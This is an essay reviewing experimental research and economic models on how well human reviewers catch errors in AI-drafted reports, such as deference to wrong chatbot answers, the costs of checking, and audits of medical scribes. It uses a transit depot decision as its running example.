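A reviewer may instead accept a draft because she is tired or has nothing to gain from finding a fault. In that case she would object more often if someone paid her to find faults or made objecting easier. A tired reviewer would also miss more faults at the end of a long session than at the start.

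### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", the authors' term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 1,372 participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

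Inside the survey, some participants could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The claim that people follow wrong AI answers about 80% of the time comes from this figure, which leaves out the questions where people didn't consult the chatbot. Across all the questions where the chatbot's answer was wrong, people consulted it and followed it about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

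People who ask for help are probably already less sure of the answer, which would also make them more likely to accept what they get. Shaw and Nave's other comparison avoids this problem because they decided at random who had a chatbot. People without one got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. People with a chatbot were also more confident overall, at 77% against 65%. Even so, if the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those who worked alone.

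In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

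Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell whether people improved because the money made them try harder or because the feedback taught them that this chatbot was often wrong. Extra effort probably explains some of the improvement, because the rewarded group also did much better than the control group without the chatbot (64.2% right against 42.4%). When the chatbot was wrong, the rewarded group got 45.5% right and the control group 30.7%. Rewards and feedback made people better at the questions, but wrong advice still reduced the share of right answers in both groups by a little under 30% relative to answering without the chatbot.

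In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second limit (72.3%) as with no limit (74.6%). But when they rejected the wrong advice, those with the time limit were less likely to find the right answer. A board member with a few minutes left before a vote could similarly doubt the 3% without having time to work out a better figure.

### What money changes on its own

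In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the money separately. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, much as a board member can send back a package that is poorly justified.

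In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people with AI, these incentives raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8%. They also asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same incentives but no AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right.

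Incentives explain some of the deference, but not most of it, at least at 10 cents a question. A professional who signs the approval has more to lose, but she may also expect that nobody will trace a bad assumption back to her.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. This is closer to a reviewer's position, since she can't choose whether the report contains a recommendation. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't.

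### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set a task closer to reviewing. They showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

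Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong. This group flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, as would be expected if they were saving effort. But they also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between workers, such as age and attitudes to AI. Neither score is far above the 57% that a worker would have got by flagging every figure.

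The extra step reduced engagement, as the paper's abstract stresses, but it didn't make the checking less accurate overall. Whether it did any harm depends on which mistake is worse. For the transport board, approving a wrong figure is probably worse than asking an unnecessary question. If the board expects anyone who doubts the 3% to supply a better forecast, it will probably hear fewer doubts and miss some that it needed to hear.

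A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The most accurate 10% of workers received £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task, so the bonus had an expected value of about 7.5 pence for an average worker. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of serious incentives.

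The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people judged the rest. This seems to count against the idea that people defer sensibly, because three wrong figures in a row should make them doubt the fourth. But the workers apparently had to spot those errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to lose trust.

Workers' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they show the size of the effect only in charts. They measured attitudes for fewer than half of the workers. Nobody can assign scepticism at random, so the sceptics may also have differed in other ways. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to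 follow its wrong answers.

Fatigue remains largely untested. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, but practice would explain the drop just as well as tiredness. Ten tables, seven puzzles or six film questions are also much less tiring than reviewing a 40-page package after a day of meetings.

### Is it the machine that people trust?

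An AI's opinion seems to influence people more than some other signs of authority do. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint, describes experiments in which 977 people judged whether research abstracts belonged in a literature review. The participants were Western graduate students, Asian graduates with bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI recommend the abstracts, see it disapprove of them or get no AI input. Each person saw some abstracts labeled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with no journal.

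The AI's verdicts strongly and consistently biased decisions in all three groups. A journal's prestige had little influence, and its main effect was to lead people to include irrelevant abstracts. So people didn't defer to everything that looked authoritative.

This still doesn't show automation bias. An AI's verdict on whether an abstract is relevant is better evidence than the journal's name, so a sensible person might also give the verdict more weight. A stricter test would show some participants the same verdicts but attribute them to a human colleague.

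### When following the AI is reasonable

Collins raises a broader objection to this kind of research. He criticizes two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who argued that anchoring makes people accept bad AI advice. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction in front of them. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice examples to match. In the main task of the first experiment, the AI was right only 58% of the time because the experimenters had reversed eight of its 36 predictions.

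Workers with 25 seconds per prediction rejected more of the reversed predictions than workers with less time, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of weaker anchoring. Collins points out that the experimenters could observe only whether a worker agreed with the AI. On that measure, a worker who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little looks the same as one who trusts the AI until she sees a reason not to.

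The experimenters told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, and a rough calculation shows that a worker who believed this should have deferred to the AI when they disagreed. Suppose she is right 65% of the time on her own, passing and failing are equally likely, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When she disagrees with an AI that is 85% accurate, the AI is right about 75% of the time (0.85 × 0.35 = 0.30, against 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.10). When she disagrees with one that is 58% accurate, it is right only about 43% of the time, so she should overrule it.

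People can also trust an AI too little. In the second of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, the conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins reanalysed a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made the forecasts worse on average. He thinks people usually adjust too much. That may be right for forecasts from a well-tested model, since the reviewer probably can't improve a good ridership forecast by instinct. It is less convincing for a report's framing, because she may know, for example, that another operator needs somewhere to park its buses.

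Collins's objection also weakens the Department for Transport's results as evidence for anchoring, because the people who amended its tool's labels may have sensibly kept the ones that were good enough.

Sensible deference could explain Marcoccia and colleagues' results. They reject that explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. The researchers also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to those models would have had fair grounds to trust the advice. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be the best choice when it performs better than the person.

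Whichever side of this dispute is right, random assignment shows that people did worse with wrong advice than they would have done alone. If a city relies on a reviewer to catch a bad forecast and she accepts it, the city is left with a bad forecast whether or not her trust in the draft was sensible. Beck and colleagues' finding about effort also holds either way, because having to type in a number has no bearing on whether the AI was right. The evidence that anchoring or automation bias is the cause is much weaker, because none of these experiments with AI used a starting figure that people knew to be worthless, or attributed the same advice to a person.

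The choice of remedy still depends on why reviewers accept drafts. A reviewer who defers sensibly needs better information about how often the drafter is wrong, but one with no incentive to look for faults may ignore that information.

### Editing a draft instead of explaining the problem

A draft may also influence people by changing their task. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, imagines an economic historian with a document that the familiar explanation can't account for but an unfamiliar one can. If she asks a language model for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will usually get a clear version of the familiar explanation. However much she edits it, she is comparing revisions with a finished text instead of building an explanation from the archive.

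Fourie describes two ways this could mislead her. One is that she judges each alternative partly by how closely it resembles the draft. In his model, the quality she perceives is the true quality, plus a bonus for similarity to the draft, plus random error. Suppose the draft's explanation deserves 6 out of 10 and its rival deserves 7, but the draft gets a similarity bonus of 2. Without random error, she would score the draft at 8 and the rival at 7, and keep the worse explanation. Writing more versions may not help, because the same bonus distorts every comparison. Fourie expects the bonus to be larger when she is less certain, and suspects the same is true when her judgment is weaker.

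The other problem is that the draft becomes the default. An author who makes no effort now has a plausible manuscript instead of a blank page. Rejecting it means working hard today for a better argument later, so she may stop before she has met her own standards. Fourie accepts that stopping early is rational when the draft is good, so a test would have to show that authors stop too early, and not just earlier than they would without a draft.

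He acknowledges that nobody has tested these predictions on scholars. In the closest experiment he cites, 2,582 people were given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public question. Their attitudes were about 0.4 points closer to that side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without help. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced. The same arguments had less effect when people only read them. If that holds for decision reports, the official who edits the depot draft may be more affected than the reviewer who only reads it.

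Fourie is writing about authors, and reviewers have always worked from someone else's finished text, so the more important change may come before the review. A human analyst writing the depot package would have had to work through the ridership counts to explain them, and might have noticed how much the trend depends on the choice of years. If the official only edits an AI draft, the reviewer may be the first person to think the problem through from the beginning, and she has the least time to do it.

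### Faults with no right answer

Most of the tasks in these experiments had a right answer, such as the price of the ball (5 cents) or the correct emissions figure under the rules. Even so, the workers in Beck and colleagues' study did much worse at spotting errors that required understanding the subject. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that depended on the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The study used only ten tables, so some of that gap may come from the particular tables.

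The 3% assumption is even harder to check, because the correct figure won't be known until the ten years are over. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the rewarded group found out immediately after each question whether their answer was right. The depot reviewer may have moved to another job by the time anyone knows whether the forecast was right, so she has little chance to learn how far to trust the next one.

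## How much checking will a sensible reviewer do?

Even an unbiased reviewer who wants to find faults may check a report only lightly, because she has other uses for her time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much checking is worth doing. Lijo is an independent researcher and the paper is unreviewed, but the algebra is short enough to verify by hand. Most of the algebra comes from search theory, which Koopman (1957) first worked on for the US Navy.

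### When checking pays

Lijo measures effort and losses in minutes. A draft is faulty with probability q, and finding the fault takes k minutes on average. Repairing it takes another R minutes. The loss from a missed fault is c minutes, and it often falls on someone else. Each extra minute of searching has the same chance of finding a fault that is still there, so the reviewer's chance of missing a fault after V minutes is e^(−V/k). She finds 63% of faults in k minutes and 86% in 2k.

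If she checks for V minutes, the expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped faults together is:

V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + c × e^(−V/k)]

An extra minute of checking saves q × (c − R)/k × e^(−V/k) minutes elsewhere, so she should continue while that saving is more than one minute. At the start, V is zero and the saving is q × (c − R)/k, so she should check only if q is above the break-even rate, q* = k/(c − R). Above that rate, her best checking time is k × ln(q/q*). If she checks for that long, the share of reports that still contain a fault is q × e^(−V/k), which equals q*.

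In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results for drafters of different quality:

| Drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Reports with an escaped fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
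| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A drafter that makes a tenth as many mistakes saves the reviewer time, but the reports she approves are no better. They improve only once the drafter makes so few mistakes that she should stop checking.

This holds if the reviewer knows how often the drafter is wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but she believes only 1% are. She then checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of reports go out with a fault. She saves about 12 minutes per report on checking and repairs, but the extra faults she misses waste about 46, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she instead thought the drafter was ten times worse than it is, she would lose only about 7 minutes per report. On these figures, a reviewer who is unsure how often the drafter is wrong should lean towards a high estimate.

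### Checking an assumption instead of a sum

Lijo's example suits a wrong figure, which a reader can find in minutes. The model can also apply to a bad assumption, such as the 3% fall in ridership, though Lijo doesn't use it that way. To take invented numbers, suppose 10% of packages like the depot one rest on a bad assumption. Exposing it takes two hours on average, repairing the package takes one hour, and acting on it wastes 100 hours of the city's work. In minutes, k is 120, R is 60 and c is 6,000.

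The break-even rate is then 120/5,940, or about 2.0%, and the best checking time is about 192 minutes. In that time, the reviewer cuts the share of packages with a bad assumption from 10% to 2%.

That calculation assumes she could find any bad assumption if she looked long enough. But many can't be found from the page alone, as the depot package shows. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) allows for this in a similar model by including some errors that no amount of review removes.

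If she can find at most 30% of bad assumptions by reading the package, her best checking time falls to about 47 minutes. In that time she catches about 10% of them, which lowers the share of packages with a bad assumption from 10% to about 9%. Even unlimited reading would leave it at 7%. The 47 minutes prevent about 58 minutes of expected loss, so the review gains the city about 11 minutes. If 5% of packages had a bad assumption instead of 10%, she would do best not to look for them at all.

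In the model, this reviewer is making the best use of her time with the document she was given, even though she misses nine bad assumptions out of ten and might look careless to an outsider.

More evidence would help the reviewer more than faster searching would. If she could search twice as fast but still find only 30% of bad assumptions, about 8% of packages would go out with one. If she searched at the old speed but had the files needed to find 60% of bad assumptions, about 6% would. She would also spend 131 minutes on the review instead of 65, because more of her effort would turn up bad assumptions.

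Faster searching may not improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. Lijo's model predicts that reviewers will miss fewer faults when searching gets easier, if they spend some of the saved time on more checking. In the study, the extra confidence may have led people to stop early instead. The study used question-answering tasks, so it is only a rough guide to decision reports.

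### Where the model is too simple

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one fault that matters, but the depot package has four. Suppose a package has a 10% chance of containing a wrong sum, with the figures in Lijo's example, and separately a 10% chance of resting on a bad assumption that the reviewer has a 30% chance of being able to find. The first minute spent on the sums prevents an expected loss of about 12 minutes, compared with about 1.5 for the first minute spent on the assumption. If the reviewer has ten minutes before the vote, she should spend all ten on the sums, even though a bad assumption would do ten times as much damage. Time pressure alone can therefore lead a reviewer to correct the arithmetic without changing the recommendation.

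The exact result about escaped faults also depends on how she searches. If she stops at the first fault she finds, Lijo calculates that 0.60% of reports go out with a fault when 30% of drafts are faulty, and 0.84% when 2% are, so a better drafter makes the approved reports slightly worse. The formula for checking time failed when Lijo tried other patterns of diminishing returns. But in all 12 of those comparisons, the reviewer who trusted the drafter too much was no slower than a well-informed one and let through at least as many faults.

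The model also treats the average search time as fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare faults, so finding a fault can take longer as drafts improve. Suppose that, in Lijo's example, a better drafter cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer needs 10 minutes to find a fault instead of 5. Escaped faults would then double to about 1.7% of reports. A higher volume of cases can also outweigh a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

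Reviewers will also find it hard to know how often a drafter is wrong. Lijo calculates that in the original example, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no faults before concluding with 95% confidence that checking isn't worthwhile. For the bad assumptions in the depot example, the same rule requires 147 clean audits. A city that closes a depot every few years will never have 147 comparable packages. The reviewer will have to guess the error rate, and a guess based on how polished the drafts look will probably be too low.

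### When someone else pays for the mistake

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer counts the full loss from a missed fault as her own. If the city closes the wrong depot, passengers and bus drivers bear most of the loss. In the depot example, a reviewer who could find every bad assumption would stop looking if she counted less than about 21% of the loss as her own. One who could find only 30% of them would keep looking only if she counted more than two-thirds of the loss, and few reviewers have that much at stake.

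*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and an employer, neither of whom is biased or misinformed. The worker decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, weighing her own effort against what success and failure mean for her. The employer cares more about failure than she does. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable to the employer when they get AI. Those who are worse at it may sensibly delegate too much and check too little, and become less valuable than they were without AI. The change can be abrupt, because a tiny difference in checking ability can tip a worker from doing the task herself to delegating it.

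An employer could try to close the gap by paying for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the drafter improves. Suppose checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort and always catches any fault, and she earns a bonus whenever the final report is correct. If 10% of drafts are faulty, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10. If 1% are faulty, it has to be at least $100. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy has this problem, although the required payment can grow more slowly under some schemes than in this example. They propose planting known faults in some of the work and paying people for catching them.

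The threat of blame should weaken in the same way, because careful checking protects the reviewer only when the draft is faulty. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-written summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that a rational firm might even choose less reliable AI to keep people engaged. This follows from the incentives, though it seems an odd way to improve a transport authority's reports.

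Her checking may also take up more time than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo count the delay that each minute of checking causes to other work in the queue. In one of their numerical examples, riskier drafts became more common and the queue grew. The chance of error below which the reviewer should let a draft through unchecked then rose from 11% to 33%. If each minute the depot reviewer spends checking takes up two minutes once the delays are included, and she can find only 30% of bad assumptions, she should do no checking instead of 47 minutes.

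Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers, so evidence that people behave this way has to come from other studies. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. That broadly fits a cost model, except perhaps for interest. But some said they hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking too little. One checked more carefully only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Such a model may therefore explain why people choose to check lightly, but not why they sometimes check too little without realizing it.

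### Who decides when the reviewer mostly approves?

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal can always overrule an agent's recommendation. She can also spend effort learning which project is best for her. If that effort fails, she approves the agent's recommendation, because she would risk choosing something worse on her own.

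Suppose the best project is worth 10 to the reviewer and the agent's favourite is worth 9 to her on average, a congruence of 0.9. Achieving a probability E of becoming informed takes effort that reduces her payoff by 5E². If the agent is informed with probability e, she can expect 9e while uninformed, so becoming informed gains her 10 − 9e. Her best choice is therefore E = 1 − 0.9e. She chooses 0.55 when the agent has a 0.5 chance of being informed, and 0.19 when that chance is 0.9. Between these two cases, the share of decisions in which the agent's recommendation prevails rises from about 23% to 73%, although her formal authority is unchanged.

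In that version, the two investigate at the same time, as when an official studies the depots while the AI system drafts. A reviewer who instead starts with a finished report already expects its recommendation to be worth 9, so learning more gains her only 1. Her best choice of E is 0.10, however likely the agent was to be informed. Her review raises her expected benefit, net of effort, from 9 to 9.05, and 90% of the time she learns nothing more and approves the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents to get involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

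A larger board doesn't necessarily help. If five members each care about a fifth of the benefit, and checking is as hard for each as for a single reviewer, each has about a 2% chance of becoming informed. The chance that at least one does is about 9%, slightly lower than for a single reviewer. Aghion and Tirole show that more principals can improve monitoring if the burden of effort rises very steeply as one person does more, since each then does a small, easy part of the work. They also find that a principal is more likely to approve without investigating when the decision is urgent.

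This deference is reasonable if the recommendation really is worth 9 out of 10. In the earlier depot example, the recommended option, closing depot A, was worth 1, while the best option, sharing it, was worth 5. A reviewer who knew that such recommendations were typically worth only a fifth of the best option would choose an E of 0.8 instead of 0.10. But she can't learn the recommendation's true value from a package that leaves out the shared depot. In the model, becoming informed means learning the value of every possible project, which is far more than careful reading can reveal.

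In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no project, so the principal can infer from any recommendation that the agent did the work. But an AI system may produce the same 40 pages whether it used ten years of ridership counts or guessed. The model's main argument for leaving an agent alone is that a human analyst who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. That argument is weaker for an AI system, which has no comparable reason to stop trying when a reviewer asks where the 3% came from.

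## How often do reviewers find faults in AI drafts when they are tested?

The tests so far don't give a detection rate that a transport board could use. Most measured something else, such as the quality of the final text or how much people edited it. The test closest to the board's situation found that polishing a proposal with AI made reviewers less likely to notice serious flaws in it.

### Two flaws in a tidy proposal

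The software company Atlassian showed 903 office workers a proposal to build a self-help website that would reduce the number of requests employees send to their IT department. The researchers planted two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by the site's traffic instead of by a fall in IT requests. The missing plan is an omission, and the wrong measure is a fault in the framing. A reader can find either flaw without hidden data or special knowledge, by asking how employees would hear about the site or whether high traffic would show that anyone's problem got solved.

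Each worker read one of three randomly chosen versions: an unpolished draft, an AI-polished one, or the polished one with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback. Compared with readers of the unpolished draft, readers of the polished version without the label were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure, and 18% less willing to give feedback.

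Atlassian's write-up gives these drops without the detection rates behind them. A 22% drop could mean that detection fell from 80% to 62%, or from 20% to 16%. The write-up calls the effect significant, though the word may be meant loosely. If the drop for each flaw was statistically significant, and the three groups were about equal in size, then roughly half or more of the unpolished draft's readers must have caught the wrong measure, because a 15% drop from a much lower rate could easily be chance.

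The drop matters less if several people read the same report. Suppose 40% of readers would catch the missing plan in the unpolished version and 31% in the polished one. If five board members read independently, the chance that at least one catches it falls only from 92% to about 85%. But real board members probably often miss the same things, and whoever notices the flaw still has to speak up.

Readers of the polished version spent 62% more time reviewing it but found fewer flaws, so a long review isn't good evidence that the reviewer was thorough. They may have spent the extra time getting through the business language. In Lijo's model of checking, where each minute of searching has the same chance of finding a fault, these results mean each flaw took at least 1.9 times as long to find, whatever the original detection rate was.

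The label seems to have worked by making the proposal look less finished. Without it, 37% of readers considered the polished proposal highly finalised, about 2.5 times the share for the unpolished one. With the label, that share fell to 21%, and readers were as willing to criticise the polished proposal as the unpolished one. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removes the effect of the polish, but its figures for the label cover finality, willingness to criticise and perceived effort, not the flaws readers found. The label also came with an explicit request for feedback, which may account for much of the effect. Nobody can truthfully tell a board that the package it is about to vote on is an early draft, but someone could still ask the board for criticism.

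Managers and people over 45 caught the flaws about as often when the draft was polished, while entry-level staff and people under 30 caught them much less often. This is encouraging because the people who approve decision reports are usually senior. But without the rates for each group, we can't tell how many managers missed the flaws in both versions. Smaller groups are also more likely to show no clear effect by chance, even if there is one.

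This is a company's own research, and a language model decided which answers counted as flagging a flaw. The experiment also tests only the effect of polish, because every version contained the same planted flaws. An AI drafter can introduce flaws as well as hide them.

Researchers also seem to edit text less when it is readable. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid experts to prepare research abstracts for an imaginary conference. When the experts didn't know who had written an abstract, they edited the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found them more readable. When they knew the source, the gap closed, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. Knowing that an abstract came from AI barely changed how much they edited it, which suggests that they had edited the AI-written abstracts less because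 of the prose and not because they trusted machines. The lighter editing may also have been justified, since nobody had planted faults in the abstracts, and a second group of experts, who judged the edited versions without knowing their source, accepted both kinds at similar rates.

### Professionals who wrote with the AI

A reviewer can also make a report worse by changing things that were right. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each person worked alone or with one of 13 language models. A task took about 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

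On the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also collected answers the models wrote without a person. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6. But people scored about 4.35 whether they worked with the best models or the weakest.

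Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and degraded strong ones. The averages fit that conclusion, but the trial doesn't establish it, because the participants never received the answers that scored above 6. They saw whatever their own prompts produced, and some may have asked for help with only part of the task. Also, if the participants were spread evenly across the models, each model had fewer than 40 people, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

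The result is more puzzling because anyone who could get the best model's full answer and submit it unchanged would probably have doubled their pay with almost no work. Perhaps people didn't know how good the answers were, or felt they had to contribute something. They apparently relied on the AI too little, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants followed its wrong answers too often. A transport board could make either mistake, by approving a bad closure or by rewriting a good recommendation into a worse one.

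The high grades also call for some caution, because the graders were also reviewing finished documents and nobody measured how well they noticed bad assumptions. If polished writing hid flaws from them, as it did from Atlassian's readers, it could account for part of the models' advantage.

People do sometimes benefit from a better model. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found that grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. The improvement may have survived because translators can compare a draft with the original text sentence by sentence, which reviewers can't do with a recommendation about bus depots.

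In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants at Boston Consulting Group gave worse advice when they used AI, even though they had the evidence to check its answer. They had to write a short note advising a chief executive which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with people inside the company. As Harvard's D3 explains in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews. Consultants without AI recommended the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also got a short introduction to writing prompts.

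GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might well notice what the interviewees said, but the way the consultants failed is still relevant to the depot. Their notes could contain correct numbers and still make the wrong recommendation, and the evidence against it was in a file they had been given. Training in prompting didn't prevent this either, though it taught them to get answers from the model rather than to review them. Unlike a board, the consultants had asked for the analysis themselves and could question it as they went.

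Two other studies of older models tested how people work with AI output more than how well they find faults in it. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), policy experts identified the topics in a set of documents. A model's list of topics overlapped heavily with the human one but missed some that were specific to particular documents. Seeing the model's suggestions made the experts faster but also seemed to anchor them. The combination of missed topics and anchoring is worrying for the depot, where the best option may depend on local circumstances.

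The other study, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), tested 206 law students on legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference to their work. AI highlighting of the complaint cut their time by 30% without lowering the measured quality of their work. But the researchers didn't test whether students would notice a misleading summary or highlighting that missed the important paragraph.

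Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, closer to review, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, the average time per check fell from 148 seconds to 83, and the employees said they trusted the summaries more. The highlighting could help them see where a summary came from, but it could also draw their attention away from the passages the model had not used, where they would find an omission.

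### Doctors who were in the room

Many doctors now routinely review AI drafts. Programs called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Two of the three products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

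Notes written by people also have faults. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They used a stricter standard for these notes, counting facts that a doctor might reasonably leave out, so the figures don't show that the scribes do better than doctors.

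To judge review, we need to know how many of these failures doctors catch before signing. According to *From authoring to editing*, an article on trainee doctors, studies of scribes in use have measured time and workload instead. One pilot shows why the catch rate is hard to measure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a survey about the errors in 356 of them. Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so the survey doesn't show how many they missed.

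*For the Record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is the best result for reviewers in any of these studies. Many of the errors were probably easy to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in context, and a clinician who was at the consultation knows what the patient said. *For the Record* warns that omissions may be harder to find.

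In studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, doctors often reject the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

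Clinicians' edits and discarded drafts are weak evidence of how often they found faults. The drafts tended to be longer than what clinicians write, so many edits may only have shortened them. The software in New York also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so some drafts went unused regardless of their quality. A doctor can also easily discard a draft and type two sentences of her own, while the transport board doesn't have time to write its own 40 pages before Monday.

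Medical experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions less than Atlassian's result for managers might suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

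The very experienced group did much better, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. They were judging a single suggestion with the image in front of them, which is simpler than reviewing a report. Collins would point out that some deference was reasonable, since the first ten suggestions had all been correct.

### Reviewers who had already done the work

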